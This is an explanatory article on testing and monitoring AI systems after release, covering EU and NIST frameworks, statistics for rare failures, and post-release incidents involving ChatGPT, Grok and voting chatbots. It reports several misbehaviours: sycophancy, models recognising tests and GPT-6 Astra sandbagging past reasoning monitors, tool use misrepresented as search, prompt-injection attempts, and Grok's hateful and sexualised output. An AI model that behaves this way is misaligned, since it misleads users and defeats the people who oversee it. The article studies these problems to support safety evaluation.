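# Testing AI systems after release, and why such checks are called anti-innovation

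## What is post-deployment testing of AI?

Post-deployment testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means running deliberate tests on an AI system that people already use. It is one of several kinds of checks after release, along with monitoring of everyday use, incident reports, audits and inspections by public authorities. Developers do most of their formal testing before anyone outside the company can use the product.

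### Models, systems and release

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, usually in a way it has learned from data. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is the product around one or more models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of what a system adds.

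The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not always clear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected definitions from laws, standards and academic papers and found 83 for systems and 43 for models, many of them vague about where one ends and the other begins. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers it learned from data, and that the system is the model plus everything else. This distinction can determine who is responsible for a failure. In a Chinese case about the application AlienChat, a court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

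A German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease shows how much of an AI system can lie outside the model. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) describes jAImes, which a non-profit foundation opened to the public in November 2025. One language model talks to the user, and another, from a different company, composes answers from a library of 221 documents. The operators steered the chatbot through the library and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, without altering either model. They revised the prompt after feedback on launch day, so from the second day people used a different system built on the same two models.

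In pre-release testing, a developer or an outsider with early access chooses the questions and conditions before the public can use the system. After release, users supply the questions, the operator's logs record the answers, and mistakes can hurt someone. The operator can respond by rewriting a prompt, replacing a model or withdrawing the product. Withdrawal doesn't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall the copies.

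### Five checks on one hospital chatbot

A software company might build a chatbot on a language model that it rents from a large AI developer, and a hospital might offer that chatbot to patients who have gone home and have questions about their medicines. Under EU law, the software company would be the provider, because it puts the chatbot on the market, and the hospital would be the deployer, because it uses the chatbot.

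Post-deployment testing begins with a tester choosing questions. For example, a hospital pharmacist might ask the live chatbot the same 200 questions each month, all with known answers, and compare the score with the previous month's. A falling score would be a sign of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. The pharmacist doesn't need access to the model's internals. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* describes a related method, in which researchers gave ChatGPT 5.4 a fixed set of forced choices between sensitive concepts that clinics are meant to rerun after each vendor update. The model answered repeated pairs identically, which is evidence that the test gives consistent results. But the trial covered only one model in one session, so it doesn't yet show that the test can detect a real change.

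Monitoring deals with what patients actually ask. The hospital might count the conversations in which the chatbot found no answer, and have clinicians read a sample of the rest. Lange and colleagues did something close to this with all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes. A separate AI model rated 1,803 of them good and flagged others for people to read. Neurologists confirmed five critical failures among the flagged conversations. In one, a user who voiced suicidal thoughts soon after a diagnosis received no crisis contacts. The neurologists then reread 100 random conversations from those rated good and found critical errors in four, including an inappropriate drug recommendation. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. Six months of informal testing before launch had caught none of these failures, though the researchers accept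 that more systematic testing might have caught some.

An incident report concerns a single event. Suppose a patient follows the chatbot's advice and takes a double dose of a blood thinner. The hospital would notify the software company and, where the law requires it, an authority. Near misses count too, so a pharmacist who spots the wrong dose in time can also report it. Civil-society groups run several databases of AI incidents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that these groups rely on public sources. An error nobody publicises is therefore unlikely to appear in their databases.

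An audit measures a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. If hospital policy promises that a nurse will see every message about suicide within ten minutes, an auditor can check whether that happens. The *International AI Safety Report* counts internal reviews as audits, while the narrower sense, used from here on, requires someone other than the team that built the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter form for the most capable general-purpose models, in which independent experts verify a company's safety claims with access to confidential information. They write that most outside assessors work from public information and products. They also warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

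Official market surveillance is the state's part of the work. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "post-market monitoring system" as the provider's own effort to collect experience from use and find out whether anything needs correcting. A "market surveillance authority" is the national body that enforces the rules. In the hospital case, the company studies its complaints, and the authority can investigate the company and order it to correct or withdraw the chatbot. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the Act's category for AI in listed sensitive areas and in safety parts of regulated products, the provider must investigate too. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

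These duties do not apply to every medical chatbot. An outside legal assessment classified jAImes as neither high-risk nor subject to medical device rules, because it offers only general information. Its operators monitored it voluntarily. "Post-market review" is the term for the legal duties and official powers that apply after release, such as monitoring, repeat tests, audits, incident reports and recalls.

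### Who can check, and what they can see

Stein and colleagues divide the relevant information into three kinds: where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and what effects follow. Different organisations hold each kind. For the hospital chatbot, the division would look roughly like this.

| Who | What they can do | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test each version; correct or retire the model | The inside of the model; customers' traffic, if it hosts the model and the contract allows |
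| Software company (provider) | Test and monitor the chatbot; change its prompt and filters | Conversations and complaints, but not the inside of a rented model |
| Hospital (deployer) | Run local tests; review conversations; report incidents; switch the chatbot off | Its own logs, staff comments and medical records |
| Regulator | Investigate; order corrections | Incident reports and whatever the law lets it demand |
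| Outside researcher or auditor | Test the public version; audit by agreement | Answers to their own questions and public data; internal records only with permission |
| Patient | Complain; report harm; donate conversations to research | Their own conversations and what came of them |

A deployer's logs can show who relies on an AI tool and for what. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Over 11 months, they counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks, sorted the users by specialty and role, and found that the busiest fifth accounted for 59% of the tasks. These counts do not show whether a given summary was right, which a clinician has to check against the patient's record. *A framework for safe,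 ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024.

Privacy rules further limit what testers can observe, sometimes deliberately. The operators of jAImes arranged for the outside AI companies to retain no data, so those companies had no conversations to study. The operators stored no names, so they could not contact the user whose suicidal message the chatbot had mishandled. They later reconsidered this design but kept it because they believed anonymity makes people more willing to disclose things they are ashamed of. Open-weight models may have no central log, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately.

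Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should combine the information that different organisations hold, for example by linking incident reports to usage data, because governments can compel companies to share. They draw more on medicine, transport and online platforms than on experience with AI, but they do identify a real gap. In the table above, the hospital can see a harmed patient and the model developer can see the model's internals, but neither can see both.

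### NIST's map of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official attempt to organize this field. It was published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The study defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, after a system has entered "at least partial working operation". A pilot on a single ward would qualify. The pharmacist's monthly test questions would too, so NIST's "monitoring" is broader than the sense used above. The study covers only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, not matters such as economic trends or how fast AI spreads.

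The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Thirty-three federal specialists attended one, and 26 invited outsiders attended another. The largest drew 157 people, and academic researchers were the biggest group. About 200 outside experts took part in all. An appendix gives total attendance as more than 250, but its figures add up to 216. Staff also collected 87 papers by starting with works they already knew and following the citations. Two reviewers then sorted participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. Participants in the large workshop drew up their own categories before they saw NIST's draft, a sensible way to keep them from simply approving it.

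Six categories came out of this. The examples here apply them to the hospital chatbot.

- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended. The hospital could track the share of correct dosing answers after a new drug comes into use.
- Operational monitoring measures the infrastructure, such as how long a patient waits for a reply at night and how often the service goes down.
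- Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact. Do patients understand that no nurse reads their messages?
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse, for instance a message that tricks the chatbot into revealing someone else's prescriptions.
- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and policies, including limits on how long the company may store conversations.
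- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties of the system with wide effects, "human flourishing" among them. A health authority might ask whether patients across a region have stopped phoning their doctors.

Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. A wrong dose caused by a malicious message is a failure of both function and security. The large-scale category also seems inconsistent with the study's choice to set societal indicators aside, since it is hard to see how anyone could measure flourishing by looking only at the system.

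Workshop participants talked proportionally more about human factors than the papers did, and less about security. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors. They may be right, but the counts depend on who attended and which papers the staff found, and they don't measure how often any kind of monitoring takes place or how well it works. The study mainly produced a long list of practical obstacles, from missing standards to cost. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's public summary, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space".

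### Where "post-market" comes from

The term "post-market" comes from the regulation of drugs and medical devices. Companies test a new drug on a fairly small number of volunteers, often chosen because they have no other illness. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of producing even one case, which a doctor could easily attribute to chance. Once a million people take the drug, regulators can expect about a hundred cases, and they also see patients who are older, sicker or on other medicines. They therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and can add a warning or remove the product.

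EU lawmakers adapted the idea for AI by taking the AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring almost word for word from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. "Post-market" refers to the period starting from what the Act calls placing on the market, which the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, describes as the first time anyone makes a system or general-purpose model available in the EU. The analogy with medicine is limited because a pill keeps its formula after approval, while a chatbot's prompt, model and documents can all change in a week. The Act's preamble, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a related reason for monitoring: some AI systems continue to learn after sale.

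People disagree about how much post-deployment testing governments should require. Opponents of legal duties after release argue that they hold back innovation by taking developers' time and money, while supporters argue that they catch harms that earlier tests miss and give customers reason for trust. Rao and colleagues heard both kinds of complaint at the NIST workshops, about the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" and about a "lack of requirements" that would make companies worry about harm to people.

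## Why can tests before release not settle whether an AI system is safe?

Supporters of duties after release first point to the limits of pre-release testing. Some failures are so rare that no affordable set of tests would trigger them. Others depend on users, tools or attackers that the testers did not anticipate, and many models can now distinguish tests from real use.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

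Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of its conversations. A single test then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n tests go well, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

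Ten thousand clean tests still allow a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or up to 30,000 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and the same service could still fail 100 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tester cannot tell from these results. The volume is realistic, since people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

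The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 50 questions, the results may be little more informative than 50 tests, and 50 tests with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of about 6%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound for 10,000 independent tests doubles to 0.06%. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volumes in the same way and repeats the calculation under three definitions, from harmful answers alone to a broad one that includes gibberish.

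A model that answers a prompt safely in a test can still give a harmful answer to the same prompt later, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely next word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama on single answers but reached only 63.9% with 10,000, so a one-answer test would not have shown this difference.

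Some of that rise could be grading error. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, nearly two-thirds of requests would look unsafe after 10,000 repeats each. But Olmo-3-7B's rate rose only from 0.3% to 17.9%, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers who can't run millions of tests can try to learn more from each one. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Claude's developer, Anthropic, instead measured each prompt's "elicitation probability". This is the chance that one answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, none of 1,000 prompts might fail on the first try, but sampling each one repeatedly might show that one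 fails 2% of the time and another 0.5%.

The forecast depends on how quickly these probabilities climb among the worst prompts. Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that people use to predict record floods, suggests that the scores at the top of the range should follow a simple pattern:

log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b

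Here ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability. By testing only 900 prompts, they can estimate how dangerous the worst of 90,000 is likely to be.

To test this forecasting method, researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful but coarse, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical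 curve.

To save computing, most of these experiments tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, which ignores every other way of conveying the same information. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained the key information. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, and their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has verified this.

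*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that forecasts tend to be too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in real use. It proposes training the model so that its worst scores follow a more regular pattern, rather than changing the forecast, and reports little or no loss of safety or performance.

Angell and colleagues found a more efficient way to measure the small probabilities themselves. They alter the internal signals of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a certain answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most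 commercial models. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tried to make its tests before release resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and replace the old model's last answer with one from the unreleased model. An AI grader counts 20 kinds of undesirable answers, such as sexual content or deception about tool use. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

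OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of one kind of misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between models, the simulation was right 84% of the time about whether it rose or fell. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, covers only some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On those, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation.

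For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's estimates were no better overall than those from an even simpler method, which was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They mainly blame differences between the test software and the real product, and calculate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have cut their largest error to about 2.5-fold.

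A better copy would not help much with very rare events. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost 500 times daily.

### Users, tools and attackers

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them at Google, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that people's real health questions often "differ dramatically" from academic test sets. People also change how they write prompts as they get used to a model, so a test set that matches real use at launch may not match it six months later. The article presents a framework rather than an experiment, but Williams and colleagues offer a rough measure of the problem. When they based their forecasts on a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024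 instead of recent ChatGPT conversations, their average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, so for ordinary chat the old prompts made the forecasts less accurate but not useless.

Long conversations are harder to cover. If a user could plausibly reply in ten ways at each turn, ten turns would allow 10 billion conversations. Some dangers also emerge only gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes self-harm and violence tests in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message, but can be clear from the whole conversation. Williams and colleagues replace only one answer at a time, so they cannot see how a user would have responded to the new answer. Their early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That is mildly reassuring about common misbehaviour, but the question remains open for harms that build up slowly.

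Tools also make AI systems harder to test before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that misuse is difficult to foresee because a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with such tools, may make hundreds of requests to other software in one job. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

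Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. At first, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original run, the relevant code and past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart. But the method depends on records of past use, which a new tool does not have.

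Developers also keep changing their products after release. The operators of jAImes, the Parkinson's chatbot, rewrote its instructions after launch-day feedback. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation, which is a reason not to treat launch test results as permanent.

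An average failure rate is a poor measure of safety against attackers, because they look for the rare cases where the model fails. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that read each reply and adjusted their next attempt, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. In separate tests of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page that an agent reads, Astra's resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Even at the higher rate, if every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries. Real attackers can also learn from one another, which a fixed test cannot reproduce.

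### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

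Models can spot ordinary tests far more easily than that range implies. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the test transcripts contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so realistic prompts removed most of the clues.

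A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers usually look for unprompted recognition in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the rates they find vary widely. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade news site. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an "extremely low" rate in its own tests. Both approaches can miss models that recognise a test but don't mention it in their reasoning.

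The effect on behaviour is less clear. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises one study in which the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models, and another in which inserting or deleting written remarks about being tested barely changed the answers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

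This uncertainty makes a good result hard to interpret. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said it had withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

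A model's ability to recognise a test is most serious a problem when the tester wants to know what the model would choose to do if it believed that nobody was checking. A model that gives a wrong drug dose out of ignorance will probably do so whether or not it recognises the test. But capability tests can also mislead. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being detected by monitors that read its reasoning.

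### What pre-release testing catches

Tests before release can reliably find the more frequent failures. If a chatbot fails in one conversation out of 1,000, then 10,000 independent and representative tests should produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in 22,000. A single reproducible failure proves that a fault exists. Developers can then fix it before release and rerun the test on later versions.

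Targeted tests can also check directly for severe dangers that rarely appear in ordinary traffic. A random sample of a million conversations might not include one serious request for help with a biological weapon, while a tester can make a hundred such requests in an afternoon. OpenAI rates traditional tests above its own simulation for rare but severe risks, and says the simulation should complement those tests rather than replace them.

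GPT-6 Astra, a recent example, reached what OpenAI calls its Critical level of cyber capability in tests before release. Given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. If OpenAI had waited for evidence from ordinary use, that evidence could have been an attack. OpenAI tightened access to the model, encrypted its files and required monitoring even for its own staff, who use models before the public does. It also described part of this work publicly before the launch.

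Some tests fall between the laboratory and full release. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend pilots, staged rollouts and silent trials. In a silent trial, a system runs alongside real work, but nobody acts on its output. If a service with 100 million daily conversations opened a new model to 1% of them, it would collect 3 million conversations in three days, the number the rule of three requires for a bound of one in a million. Somebody would still have to grade them all, and any failure outside a silent trial would reach a real person.

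A staged rollout is useful only if the developer can stop it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop its spread after publication, so only tests done before then can change the decision to release it. The same reasoning applies to any system whose first serious failure could do irreversible harm, even if the operator quickly switched it off.

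## Which harms of general-purpose AI came to light only after release?

Most of the best-known failures of released chatbots happened often enough that a modest test could have found them. The developers either had no such test or gave too little weight to the warnings they received.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The update made the model sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

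The update did well on OpenAI's fixed question sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its written rules for the model discouraged it. In a trial with a small number of ordinary users, people seemed to like the new version, but some of the staff who tried it by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and released the update.

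Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely, and this update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the votes helped weaken the main score, which had kept flattery in check. The trial shared this weakness because it counted the same kind of votes, and a model trained to collect thumbs-ups will probably do well on that measure.

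By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for up to five days in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

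OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. Better pre-release testing would very likely have caught the sycophancy, since it became obvious within days of ordinary use. Evidence from real users can also mislead, as it did here when OpenAI decided to launch because of it.

### Self-harm in long conversations

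In its account, OpenAI also mentions research on emotional reliance, or dependence on a chatbot for support, which was not yet part of its release tests. That gap looked more serious in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversations and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's automated filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

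In its court reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said he had evaded its safeguards and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Much of this could be true alongside the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in many conversations and respond dangerously in others. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. Tests that consist of single questions about suicide would tend to miss this weakness.

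In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant about 1.2 million people. The figure does not measure how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. OpenAI also introduced parental controls and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

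Better tests would probably have caught part of the problem. A second model can play a distressed user for hundreds of turns, which should show whether the safeguards weaken, but it can't show how a particular teenager will respond over several months. If the allegation about the 377 flags is right, OpenAI's software had already detected the danger, but there was no person or procedure to act on it.

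### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, a change to its code restored old instructions not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It made some of the Nazi references unprompted.

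The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies. xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. In a statement that evening, reproduced in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), it credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify such problems quickly.

xAI looked for the cause using ablation, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed, and had an explanation within days. The same experiment before release would almost certainly have exposed the fault if the testers had included some hateful threads for Grok to imitate. In its explanation, xAI does not mention testing the change before it went live.

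xAI had promised better checks only two months earlier. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to its instructions. The company said it would prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The July fault came from a code update, so a review of direct edits to the instructions might not have covered it. A routine test of Grok's actual answers would have worked for either fault.

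### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

By 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, or roughly 43% of all the images. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two analyses used different definitions, but their similar results make a large error unlikely.

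The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a higher total of 3 million because it also counted men and children and covered 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and that the group applied that share to about 4.6 million images.

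The group's most widely repeated figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less certain. It implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth either way, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. Even the low end of that range would be a grave failure. Vergnolle (2026) treats the estimate as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writing "at least 23,000".

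The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. In her legal analysis of the case, Vergnolle notes that X had previously produced three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

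Outsiders warned of the problem within days, but the response was slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sampled sexualised images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that images from removed posts remained available at direct web addresses. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the tool was still running in the United States with little government intervention. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on xAI's platform. The EU has since banned "nudifier" tools.

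A tester could have found this fault in minutes by asking Grok to undress the people in ten photographs, but xAI may not have treated the result as a reason to stop. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence on motive is indirect, but if she is right, more testing would have helped only if someone could have made xAI act on the results. Independent checks were also difficult. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised AI images on the platform.

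### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot's correct answer about election rules can become wrong after release. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They used 15 ordinary questions and five misleading ones for each state, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

For the ordinary questions in English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The researchers chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the national error rate may be lower. They also asked each question only once, which makes small differences between chatbots unreliable.

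Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on Anthropic's own election tests but could still mislead voters. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that the model responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 prompts, half of them attempts at misuse and half legitimate requests. On other prompts about the midterm elections, it searched the web 95% of the time. Neither score measures whether its answers about voting were correct. De la Fuente and colleagues tested this with web search switched on and found that 64% of Sonnet's answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

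Anthropic already knew about this type of error. It reported that outside experts had found in earlier tests that a previous version of Claude sometimes gave outdated answers about voter registration. By contrast, all six chatbots handled the misleading questions well, each endorsing false claims at most 4% of the time. Developers seem to have worked harder on preventing disinformation than on preventing errors about deadlines and identity documents.

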